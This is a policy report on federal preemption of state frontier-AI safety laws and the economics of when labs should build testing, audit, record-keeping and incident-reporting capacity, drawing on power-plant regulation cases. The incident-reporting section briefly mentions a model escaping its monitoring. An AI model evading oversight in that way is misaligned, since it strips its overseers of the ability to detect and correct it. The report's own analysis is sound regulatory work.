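# Federal preemption of state AI laws and how frontier labs prepare for state testing and audit duties

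## State testing duties, federal preemption and what a lab has to build

Since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Meanwhile, the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against one such attempt, a moratorium that would have barred states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, but others followed. A lab therefore has to decide how much to spend on meeting a state duty that Congress or a court may remove before it takes effect.

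How much that doubt affects a lab's willingness to prepare depends partly on the law, because some ways of overriding a state statute are much more available than others. It also depends on the kind of preparation. A company that hires an auditor to meet a duty loses something if the duty disappears, but it probably loses nothing by having worked out how to respond to a safety incident.

All three laws place their heaviest duties on the "large frontier developer", broadly a company that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for instance, a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.

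### Three duties under one name

People use "testing mandate" loosely to mean any of three duties: to disclose what testing a company did, to have outsiders test its models, or to have an outsider audit its compliance. California, New York and Illinois all require disclosure, and Illinois also requires the audit. None of these states requires developers to have outsiders test their models.

The disclosure duty is much the same everywhere, and the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the state's law SB 53, is the model for the rest. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it measures and manages catastrophic risk. Its ten topics include the use of third parties to assess that risk. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their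 results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Apparently they need not take part at all, since the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds "if any" when describing this item.

Disclosure has more force than this suggests, because a developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. A lab that promises outside testing in its framework is legally required to carry it out until it amends the document, and it must publish a justification for any material amendment within 30 days. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to promise less. However, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, counts holding developers to their safety commitments as a merit of mandated transparency.

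In an external evaluation, people outside the company that built a model test its capabilities or safeguards. Evaluators need access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and they produce new evidence about what it can do. California took a partial step towards this in September 2026 with SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems, but the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

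A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a company follows the law and its own published framework. An auditor can do much of this work from documents and interviews, without running new tests. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), calls this a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is accurate if "verification" means checking the company's conduct. A lab could pass its audit by fully following a weak framework while it has a dangerous model on the market, or fail over missing reports even though outside testers had found its model harmless.

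### How federal law can displace a state duty

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), divides the case law into express and implied preemption.

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that federal law overrides state law. The federal motor vehicle safety statute, for example, bars states from enforcing vehicle safety standards that differ from the federal ones.

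Courts infer implied preemption from a statute's structure and purpose. Sometimes they infer that Congress has occupied a whole field. In that case, even state rules that agree with federal law are invalid. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not run its own registration scheme for foreigners because Congress had already enacted a complete one. In other cases, the state and federal laws conflict. The Court has given the example of a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. Nobody could sell an avocado and obey both bans. A state law also conflicts with federal law if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

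Much of the argument over AI preemption is about whether a federal rule would be a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Federal hazardous-waste law is a floor because it lets states impose stricter requirements. A federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued that Honda was negligent under state law for designing a car without a driver's airbag. The Supreme Court held that federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraint systems, so a state rule requiring airbags would defeat the federal aim.

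The line between the two is not always clear in advance. Adkins and colleagues compare *Geier* with *Williamson v. Mazda*, a case about rear seatbelts in which a federal regulation also gave manufacturers a choice. In *Williamson*, the Court let the state claim proceed because it did not regard that choice as a significant federal objective. A loosely worded federal AI statute could similarly leave labs unsure of their state duties for years after Congress passes it.

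Courts can also strike down a state law that no federal law preempts. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule that required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state. Under the test from that case, a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefit.

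Opponents of state AI laws have tried to use the *Pike* test against them. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) thinks this is unlikely to work against the frontier safety laws. The *Pike* Court noted that it was not dealing with safety legislation. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the majority held that a state law generally survives unless it purposefully favours in-state businesses over out-of-state ones, and even critics of the AI laws mostly accept that those laws don't do this.

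An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself. It is an instruction from the president to federal officials, not a law enacted by Congress, so state judges do not have to put it above their own state's law. Bullock makes this point about Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge, list and penalise state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, but does not purport to preempt any. Signing the order did not change labs' duties under California law. The agencies' later actions could matter more, since a federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it.

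### What a lab has to build

Compliance capacity is the staff, records, internal controls, tester access and auditor contracts a company needs to meet a duty on time. There is little public evidence on how long each part takes to build, so the best proxy is the lead time legislators allowed. California allowed about three months between the governor's signature on SB 53 in late September 2025 and the law's start on 1 January 2026. New York allowed about nine months between the final amendments and the start date, and Illinois allowed almost eighteen months for its audit. These lead times reflect political bargaining as well as practical need, so they are only a rough guide.

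For an established lab, the written framework is the quickest part. New York legislators observed in the opening findings of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry practice, which probably explains why California could give labs only three months to comply. A newcomer would need longer, since it has to decide which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A lab can easily reuse the document because the three states work from a common template, as Davis Wright Tremaine found in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Cooley lists parts of the European Union's AI Act among the rules that call for similar disclosures. If a federal statute overrode all three state laws, only the European use would remain. Even then, a lab would find it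 hard to withdraw a published framework, because staff and journalists will notice a dropped promise even when no state can punish it.

Record-keeping is the one part that a company cannot put off. Setting up a system to log test results and release decisions might take only a few months, but an auditor who arrives in 2028 will want evidence of how the company reached its decisions, and notes reconstructed afterwards are poor evidence. All three states require a developer that publishes a redacted document to keep the unredacted version for five years, and Illinois requires it to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. Good records are useful even without a state law, for instance when engineers need to trace a fault. They can also hurt the company, since an opponent in a lawsuit may demand them.

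Internal controls are the rules and named people that make staff do what the framework promises. They cover who approves a release, who can stop one, and how a worried engineer reaches the board. Writing the rules may take weeks, but making them work in a company that ships models quickly probably takes several releases, because the controls operate when a model is released. The Illinois General Assembly included these controls in the audit, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance, and also required an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns. If the duty disappears, a lab can reassign the people within a quarter and would lose mainly the time that senior managers had put in. How much it would want to dismantle depends on whether it valued the controls apart from the legal duty.

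None of the three laws requires labs to give outside testers secure access, so there is no statutory lead time for setting it up. A lab needs accounts with the right permissions, confidentiality terms, engineers to support the testers, and protection against leaks of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The first arrangement is likely to be slow, perhaps taking several months, and later ones are likely to be much faster because each new group of testers can use the same set-up. An Illinois auditor gets more limited access. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may confine the review to its own premises and restrict copying and note-taking. A lab that has only prepared a reading room for auditors would start nearly from scratch if a later law required it to let outsiders test its models.

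The auditor contract depends most on people outside the company. In Illinois, the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. These rules limit the number of eligible auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the period before 2028 as time for the AI safety community to build auditing expertise. The statute supports that reading, since a company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after the start date gets only 90 days. Legislators seem to have thought that a lab could find an auditor fairly quickly once auditors were available.

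An audit contract is easy to cancel for a fee. It also has the lowest residual value of any part of a compliance investment (the share that stays useful if the state duty ends), unless another audit duty replaces the old one. The Illinois federal equivalence clause makes a replacement more likely. It lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the standard must include audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois.

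To report incidents, a lab needs a definition of what counts, someone on call to apply it, and a route to the right agency. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report after they have reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California's general deadline is 15 days, so a lab that builds for the 72-hour deadline can meet it as well. Three months was enough to prepare for California's requirement, and a company that already handles security breaches can adapt its existing process. If the state duties disappear, the lab will no longer need the forms and agency contacts, but it will still benefit from being able to notice quickly that a model has escaped its monitoring.

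### Whether, what and when

A lab may be unsure whether a state duty will be binding, what it will require, or when it will start. These uncertainties affect different parts of the lab's preparation.

Doubt about whether a duty will bind comes mostly from the federal government. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would preempt state laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the same draft would have required federal audits of the frontier labs twice a year. A lab could therefore be almost sure that Congress would preempt the Illinois audit duty and still expect to need an auditor. The relevant risk for the auditor contract is that no audit duty will apply at all,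 which is less likely than the Illinois duty failing.

So far, uncertainty about what state testing and audit laws will require has come from the states themselves. California's SB 53 at one stage included independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The state's financial regulator now has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency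 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not name any. A lab can reasonably put off designing its audit in detail until someone names them, but it has much less reason to put off keeping records, since any plausible version of the audit duty would draw on them.

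Labs can be unsure when a duty starts even when nobody disputes the duty itself. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Coverage depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company may learn only in January that it has crossed the $500 million line, and its 90 days to retain an auditor start then. A temporary federal freeze would add to the uncertainty. A three-year freeze would postpone the state duties without repealing them, unless Congress extended it or replaced it with a permanent rule. A lab that stopped keeping records during the freeze would have a three-year gap in them at its first audit.

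## How doubt about a law's survival changes the case for early preparation

A lab risks spending money it cannot recover if it prepares early for an uncertain state duty, but waiting risks rushed preparations and penalties for lateness. Economists have analyzed this choice for factories, mines and oil wells, and most of their reasoning applies to compliance.

### The value of waiting

Business students learn to invest when a project's expected income, discounted to today's money, at least covers its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that this rule fails when a firm cannot recover its money but can delay investing. In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the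 factory's expected income is worth $1,100, so building today brings an expected gain of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected gain is $386 in today's money. The firm gives up a year's sales but avoids paying $800 for a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell. Building today would be the better choice only if the probability of a price rise were at least 88%.

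The right to build later resembles a financial option, which lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price but does not oblige them to. A firm gives up this option when it builds, and Pindyck counts the loss as part of the cost of building. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies the theory to hiring as well as to equipment. Labs' compliance capacity consists largely of people, and Pindyck regards hiring as partly irreversible because firms pay to recruit, train and dismiss staff.

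Uncertainty can greatly strengthen the case for waiting. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) calculated that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. That figure can't be applied directly to a lab preparing for a state audit duty, because the duty has a start date and their model assumes the opportunity to invest never expires.

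Bernanke (1980) offers a more useful rule for a lab in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1983. A firm should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Possible good news does not affect this comparison, because a firm that would invest after good news gains nothing by waiting for it. Economists call this the bad news principle. Maoz explains that, for a given current return, a firm's willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. For a lab preparing for a state law, the bad news is federal preemption. *Investment under Uncertainty*, a paper with the same title as the book, reports an experiment with students and professional traders that gives the principle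 some support.

Bernanke illustrates his argument with a country that imports energy from a newly formed cartel. Its investors can buy energy-intensive machines, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which pay best if it lasts. Both kinds are certain to make money, yet investors may buy neither for a while, since the wrong choice would tie up their resources permanently. The longer the cartel lasts, the more confident they become that it will survive, and eventually they buy energy-saving machines in a rush. The pause is most likely when the probability of the cartel's survival is far from both zero and one.

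He also argues that uncertainty doesn't affect when to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon, because waiting is useful only when it brings information. If an audit duty will still be in litigation two years after it takes effect, a lab gains little by waiting for a ruling and has to decide based on the law's current odds of surviving.

### A two-period model of a compliance duty

A simple model applies this reasoning to a lab. In the first period, the lab knows only the probability p that the state duty will survive. By the second, it knows whether the duty survived.

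The lab can build its compliance capacity in the first period at a cost of K. If it waits and the duty survives, it must build late at a cost of K(1+m), where m is the premium for rushing. It also bears D, the expected cost of penalties and delay. If it waits and the duty falls, it pays nothing. If it has built early and the duty falls, a share s of K keeps its value. The expected costs are therefore:

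Building now: K − (1−p)sK

Waiting: p[K(1+m) + D]

Building now is cheaper when the upper expression is smaller than the lower one. Moving every term that contains p to one side gives the threshold:

p > K(1−s) / [K(1+m−s) + D]

An equivalent form is p(mK + D) > (1−p)(1−s)K. The left side is the extra cost of being late, multiplied by the probability that the lab will have to build. The right side is the money the lab cannot recover, multiplied by the probability that the duty does not survive. This is Bernanke's rule, except that a lab pays for lateness only if the duty survives, while a firm that delays in his model always faces a higher building cost.

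Suppose, for illustration, that K is $10 million, m is 0.5 and D is $3 million. If none of the investment keeps its value, building now costs $10 million and waiting costs $18 million × p, so the lab should build early if p is above about 0.56. If 60% of the investment keeps its value, the lab can lose only $4 million by building early, and the threshold drops to 0.33. At 90%, it can lose only $1 million, and the threshold is 0.11. A lab that gives the duty a 40% chance should therefore hold off on an auditor contract that has no other use, but start building now an incident-reporting system that it would mostly want anyway.

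The thresholds also depend on how much it costs to be late:

| Share of K that keeps its value | Cheap lateness (m = 0.2, D = 0) | Base case (m = 0.5, D = $3 million) | Costly lateness (m = 0.5, D = $15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The last column might apply to a lab that had to hold back a major model while it found an auditor, because the lost sales could easily exceed a fine. A lab cannot reliably reconstruct records later, so for records m is effectively very large and the threshold is close to zero.

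A federal audit duty could replace a state one, so p should be the probability that some law, state or federal, will require the capacity. Suppose a lab thinks the Illinois audit duty has a 40% chance of surviving and that, if it fails, there is a 50% chance a federal audit duty will replace it. If the same auditor contract would satisfy both, p is 0.7, and the lab should sign early even if the contract has no other use.

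Residual value works like a right to sell part of the investment back. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* shows that the option to disinvest generally raises a firm's incentive to invest, while the option to expand later lowers it. Some residual value may come from customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs related to its safety, so the provider can charge them more for access to a safer one. Safety work therefore has value even without a legal duty, but customers who will pay for a safer model may pay nothing for a well-organised audit file. If the lab also gets these benefits when the duty survives, the threshold stays the same, because a lab that builds late gets them in that case too.

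### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out discounting, which lowers the present value of later costs. With a 10% interest rate and one year between the periods, the threshold with no residual value rises from 0.56 to 0.61. Two well-informed lawyers might disagree about p by much more than that.

Running costs could matter more. A lab that hires compliance staff a year early pays an extra year of salaries, which the model can include only by making K larger for early builders. Once it has hired them, though, the lab may keep them even if the duty lapses. Pindyck gives the example of copper mines that opened when prices were high in the 1970s and stayed open through the very low prices of the mid-1980s, because closing and reopening a mine is expensive. A lab facing a three-year federal freeze would have a similar reason to keep its team, especially if it expected the state duties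 to return.

Whether a lab should wait depends partly on its rivals. Stokey (2013) notes in *Wait-and-See* that delay makes sense for a firm only if competitors are unlikely to take the opportunity in the meantime. A lab can write its own safety framework whatever its rivals do, but they may book the few qualified auditors first. If several labs wait for the same court ruling and then hire at once, m rises for all of them. Competition doesn't necessarily remove the case for waiting, though. Pindyck (1991) finds in *A Note on Competitive Investment under Uncertainty* that uncertainty reduces irreversible investment even when firms can freely enter the market.

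The analysis also leaves out reputation. If a lab has publicly promised an outside audit and would lose trust by dropping that promise, it has less to gain from waiting to see whether the law survives.

### Doubt as a reason to delay

This theory most directly predicts that doubt about preemption makes labs put off preparation. Stokey's model supports this prediction. In the model, a firm knows that the government will change a tax rate once, but not what the new rate will be. The firm always stops investing for a time before the change, then carries out the postponed projects in a burst. If the change is far off, the pause does not begin immediately.

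Ulph and Ulph reach a related conclusion about environmental policy. When a government cannot bind its successors, companies have less incentive to invest, while the current government has more reason to want them to. A state legislature might respond by raising penalties, but the increase can need to be large. In the illustrative case with no residual value, if p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the state would have to raise D from $3 million to more than $10 million to make early building worthwhile again. Pindyck similarly thinks that, in economic policy generally, stability and credibility may do more for investment than tax incentives.

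In their theoretical paper *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, however, Hassett and Metcalf (1994) find that uncertainty speeds up investment when tax rates stay constant for years and then jump, as they tend to do. A firm may, for instance, hurry to use a favourable tax rule while it lasts. Building audit capacity early brings no comparable temporary reward, so Stokey's model seems closer to a lab's position.

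Long lead times are a better reason to doubt that labs will wait. CFO's *holding tomorrow* (2013) describes the argument in an influential 1996 paper that uncertainty can spur investment when projects take years to build. A lab that needs nine months to prepare cannot wait for a ruling due three months before the deadline. Pindyck reports the opposite effect from a model he built with Saman Majd, where slower construction makes a firm more cautious because the project's value may change before it is finished. But the firm in that model has no deadline. When a law has a fixed start date, slow preparation also makes a late start more harmful to the lab, and this effect probably matters more.

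If a lab suspended negotiations with auditors when a preemption bill advanced and signed a contract soon after the bill failed, that would be evidence that doubt about the law had delayed its preparation. Steady preparation through both events would be evidence against this. Inactivity long before a deadline is weak evidence either way, because the lab might have plenty of time. Its behavior becomes informative when the time left is about equal to the time it needs to prepare.

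### Trial audits and other small steps

A lab can prepare in stages. It could commission a trial audit of one model release, then decide whether to continue. Pindyck compares such investments to drug development, in which each completed stage gives the company the option to pay for the next.

He draws on work by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman, who showed that an early stage that yields information can be worth paying for even when the whole project looks unprofitable. In a variation on the widget example, the factory costs $1,200 and the firm can build it only this year. Its expected income is worth $1,100, so the firm should not build it on present knowledge. But if a $50 study would reveal next year's price, the firm should buy the study and build only if the price will rise. The expected gain is $150 after the cost of the study.

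The comparison with a trial audit is imperfect. In a trial audit, the lab finds missing records and unclear lines of authority, which gives it a better estimate of K, but it learns nothing about what Congress will do. If the lab is uncertain only about whether the state law will survive, the trial has no informational value.

A trial's greater benefit is probably that it reduces the cost of being late. Suppose a trial costs $1 million on top of the main programme, cuts m from 0.5 to 0.2 because the auditor already knows the company, and cuts D from $3 million to $1 million. With no residual value, holding a trial and then waiting costs $1 million plus $13 million multiplied by p. This is cheaper than waiting without a trial if p is above 0.2, and cheaper than building everything now if p is below about 0.69. Doubt within that wide range therefore favours the trial over both alternatives.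 Bernanke suggests a similar exception to his own theory, noting that learning by doing could encourage investment in some uncertain situations.

A trial audit has this advantage only if it shortens later work. An outside review of a single document, with no access to staff or internal records, might produce a favourable press release but leave the lab almost as unprepared as before. The case for preparing in stages would be stronger if labs commissioned limited audits, fixed what the auditors found and expanded the work as the law became more secure. If labs that had run trials still took as long to prepare as other labs, the case would be much weaker.

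### General and law-specific capacity

Doubt about what a law will require affects how specialised a lab's preparation should be. Pindyck describes a model, developed with Hua He, of a company that makes two products and cannot predict demand for either. It can buy cheaper machines that each make only one product or more expensive machines that make both. A lab faces a similar choice between a system designed around one state's expected audit rules and a more general system of records, controls and incident reporting.

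Suppose some duty will certainly bind the lab, and a system built for one law costs $10 million while a general one costs $12 million. If the final rule differs from what the lab expected, the specific system is useless and the lab must build a new one late, for $18 million. The general system therefore has a lower expected cost unless the lab is at least 89% sure of what the rule will require. This calculation overstates the case for the general system because it assumes that system will satisfy any version of the rule without changes.

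Because the state laws overlap, labs can practically prepare for them together, but this general preparation can still miss a condition specific to one law. A lab that had spent two years working with a consultant in which it owned shares, for instance, could not use that consultant for the Illinois audit, because the state forbids such financial ties. Some checks for these conditions take so little effort that they are worth doing early.

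Labs that follow this argument would first build records and reporting systems that work across states, and add state-specific forms and audit plans only after regulators had settled the details. If a lab spent heavily on one state's draft rules early on, that would suggest it was confident about what the final rules would say or had other reasons to spend early, such as wanting to influence the final version.

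### The rewards of being early

A lab that prepares early may also be able to affect the rule itself. The Illinois Act doesn't name its auditing standards, so the methods used in the first few audits could become the accepted ones. A lab that helped develop those methods would have less to change later, and its rivals might have more.

If large customers wanted the reassurance of a completed audit, a prepared lab could also win contracts while its rivals were still looking for auditors. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, observe that sellers who exceed minimum standards often win public acclaim, especially on environmental matters. In the two-period model, such gains reduce the cost of building now and so lower the threshold.

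But an unprepared industry has some power too. In *When the weak win*, Damania (2001) asks why old and polluting industries are slow to adopt cleaner technology and yet often succeed in lobbying for weaker rules. He explains this by treating investment as a credible commitment. By the same logic, a lab that has not built audit capacity can truthfully tell legislators that it will miss the deadline. If enough labs can say this, the state may postpone the duty, and the early builder will have paid for an advantage it never receives. The early builder will also have shown that compliance is possible, which could encourage legislators to demand more.

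The case for preparing early would be stronger if a regulator adopted a method that one lab had developed first, or if a prepared lab publicly opposed a delay that its rivals wanted. The case would be weaker if a duty were postponed because most labs were unready, or if prepared labs turned out to support preemption as eagerly as unprepared ones, since a lab that expected to benefit from its rivals' difficulties should want the duty to stay in force.

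### Lobbying to change the odds

A lab can also spend money to lower p, the chance that the law survives. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models and that OpenAI argued state rules could impose burdensome compliance requirements.

In the model, such spending can replace preparation because it lowers the expected cost of waiting. With no residual value, a lab that has not built expects to pay $18 million multiplied by p, so each percentage point off the duty's chance of survival lowers that expected cost by $180,000. A lab that has already built has spent its $10 million and would save only future running costs. Suppose p starts at 0.6, so that building now is slightly cheaper than waiting. If lobbying could reduce p to 0.4, the lab would wait instead, and its expected cost would fall from $10 million to $7.2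 million. It would be willing to pay up to $2.8 million for that change. However, preemption helps every lab that has not prepared, so each has a reason to let the others pay or to share the cost through a trade association.

The same fall in p would not affect a system that kept 90% of its value, because its threshold is only 0.11. Successful lobbying should therefore reduce spending on auditor contracts much more than on records or incident response.

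Farzin and Zhao, in *Pollution Abatement Investment When Firms Lobby Against Environmental Regulation*, study a company that expects a higher pollution tax and can spend on cleaner equipment, lobbying or both. They find that lobbying crowds out investment in cleaner equipment, and that more effective lobbying crowds out more of it. A company that wants a smaller tax increase on a fixed date should spend a lump sum on that date, while one that wants to delay the tax should spend continuously and at a rising rate. If labs behave the same way, securing and extending a temporary moratorium would require sustained lobbying, and the most politically influential labs would prepare least.

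Lobbying and preparation can also support each other. A lab that has built its own testing and audit systems may lobby for a federal rule that closely matches them. If it succeeds, more of its investment keeps its value after the state duty ends, so s rises even as the state law's chance of survival drops. Lobbying records alone are not enough to tell this lab from one that hopes to avoid any duty. The terms it asks for are better evidence, as is whether its compliance spending slows while its lobbying grows.

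## What firms did in earlier disputes over rules that might not survive

For two decades, American power companies have had to decide whether to buy equipment to comply with environmental rules that a court or a new administration might cancel. Their choices are a good test of the prediction that firms wait when a rule may not survive, because public records show what each plant installed and when. Carmakers faced a similar decision over California's emission standards, though their reasons are harder to determine.

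### Plants that waited for a ruling

In May 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would cut sulfur dioxide from power plants in 28 eastern states starting in 2010. Plants already needed one permit for each ton they emitted, and the rule would require two. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the regulated area, went to court to be left out, so their plants had a better chance of escaping the rule than plants in the other 25 states. Other lawsuits threatened the whole rule, but they probably affected all plants about equally.

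Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, used this difference to measure the effect of legal uncertainty. The working paper covers 1,161 coal-burning units, 81 of them in the three states that sued. Among units without a scrubber, a large installation that removes sulfur from exhaust gas, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to install one by 2009 than those elsewhere under the rule. Their owners relied more on buying permits, and there is weaker evidence that they switched to low-sulfur coal. Both methods have higher ongoing costs than a scrubber but are easy to stop.

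In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota from the rule but kept Florida and Texas under it. Scrubbers take one to two years to install, and in 2010 units in Florida and Texas became more likely than others to add them. None of the nine Minnesota units without scrubbers added one in 2010 or 2011. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that plants whose coverage was in doubt reduced pollution by 13% less on average, and that delay added $124 million to compliance costs.

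Plants in the three states were newer and cleaner than the rest, so they might have bought fewer scrubbers anyway. Dorsey matched them with similar units elsewhere, and separately looked only at companies that ran plants in both groups. In both comparisons, the plants in the three states still cut their emissions less. They had not lagged behind the others under an earlier acid-rain programme.

The bigger problem in applying this result to AI labs is that the plants risked little by waiting. A plant without a scrubber in January 2010 could keep buying permits. Illinois offers no such alternative to a lab that has no auditor when its audit duty begins, so a lab should be less willing to wait than these plants were.

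Doubt also had much less effect on plants whose prices were set by state regulators, since they could often recover the cost of equipment from their customers. In Texas, which had both price-regulated plants and plants that sold at market prices, the effect on emissions was about two-thirds smaller at the regulated ones. Labs can't count on recovering their costs this way, so the plants that sold at market prices are the better comparison.

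Companies may also doubt that a law will last because of the legislature's record. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, examined how power companies in those states responded to a different policy, the renewable portfolio standard, which requires a minimum share of renewable electricity. Companies invested less in new renewable plants in states that had repealed their restructuring laws.

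*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), an earlier presentation of the research, reports that after a state adopted a renewable standard, average yearly investment rose by 176 megawatts in states without a repeal and by 63 megawatts in states with one. These are raw averages, but a gap remained after Fabrizio controlled for factors such as electricity prices, population and political leanings. Repeals are an indirect measure of doubt, since a state that abandons one electricity law need not abandon another, and there were only eight of them.

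The presentation also reports that companies built more plants where a state's own standard created demand that existing plants couldn't meet, but that a past repeal cancelled most of this response. A past repeal did not weaken their response to unmet demand in the wider region. A wind farm with customers in other states has more residual value if one state repeals its standard.

### The mercury rule and *Michigan v. EPA*

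Power companies had good reason to doubt that the EPA's mercury rule would survive. A court threw out the agency's first attempt in 2008, and several states challenged the second, the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, after the EPA completed it in February 2012. Plants had until April 2015 to comply and could readily get an extension to April 2016. A plant that missed its deadline had to close, stop running or change fuel, and could not buy permits instead.

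On 29 June 2015, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered compliance costs when deciding whether to regulate at all (Jones Day, *Supreme Court Rejects EPA Mercury Rule for Power Plants and Raises Questions*, 2015). However, the Court left the mercury rule for power plants in force and sent the case back to a lower court. Lederman (2015) reported in *After mercury ruling, higher scrutiny of Obama climate rules* that industry advocates thought the victory had come largely too late, because many plants had already closed or installed expensive equipment.

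Data from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) mostly support them. According to EIA, 64.3% of coal capacity already had suitable equipment at the end of 2012, less than a year after the EPA issued the final mercury rule. Companies can't have built most of that equipment for this rule, since a scrubber takes about 50 months. They had probably bought much of it to meet earlier federal and state limits, so the rule cost them less than it would have cost an unprepared industry.

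The rest of the industry acted late. EIA's *Coal plants installed mercury controls to meet compliance deadlines* (2017) reports that plants with 87 gigawatts of capacity, more than a quarter of the national total, added controls between January 2015 and April 2016. Plants with 142 gigawatts had obtained extensions. Some of this work must have finished after the Supreme Court ruled, so it is true that most plants in the industry as a whole had prepared by then, but not most of those that still had controls to install.

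These late builders mostly chose activated carbon injection, which blows powdered carbon into the exhaust to absorb mercury. It cost about $11 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $228 for a scrubber, and took 12 to 18 months to install. The EIA describes this as a strategy of seeking extensions and buying cheap, flexible equipment. Even so, lead times left companies little room to wait for the Court, whatever they expected it to decide. A company with an April 2016 deadline had to start installing carbon injection by about April 2015, two months before the ruling, and one that needed a scrubber had to begin almost as soon as the EPA issued the rule.

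Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2024), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, tried to estimate those odds as the companies saw them. They studied 310 coal generators that sold power at market prices. Of these, 93 were in states whose own rules on toxic emissions had faced few serious legal challenges, and the other 217 were subject only to the contested federal rule.

| Years before enforcement | Settled state rules: installed controls | Settled state rules: closed | Contested federal rule: installed controls | Contested federal rule: closed |
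|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 30 | 5 | 14 | 69 |

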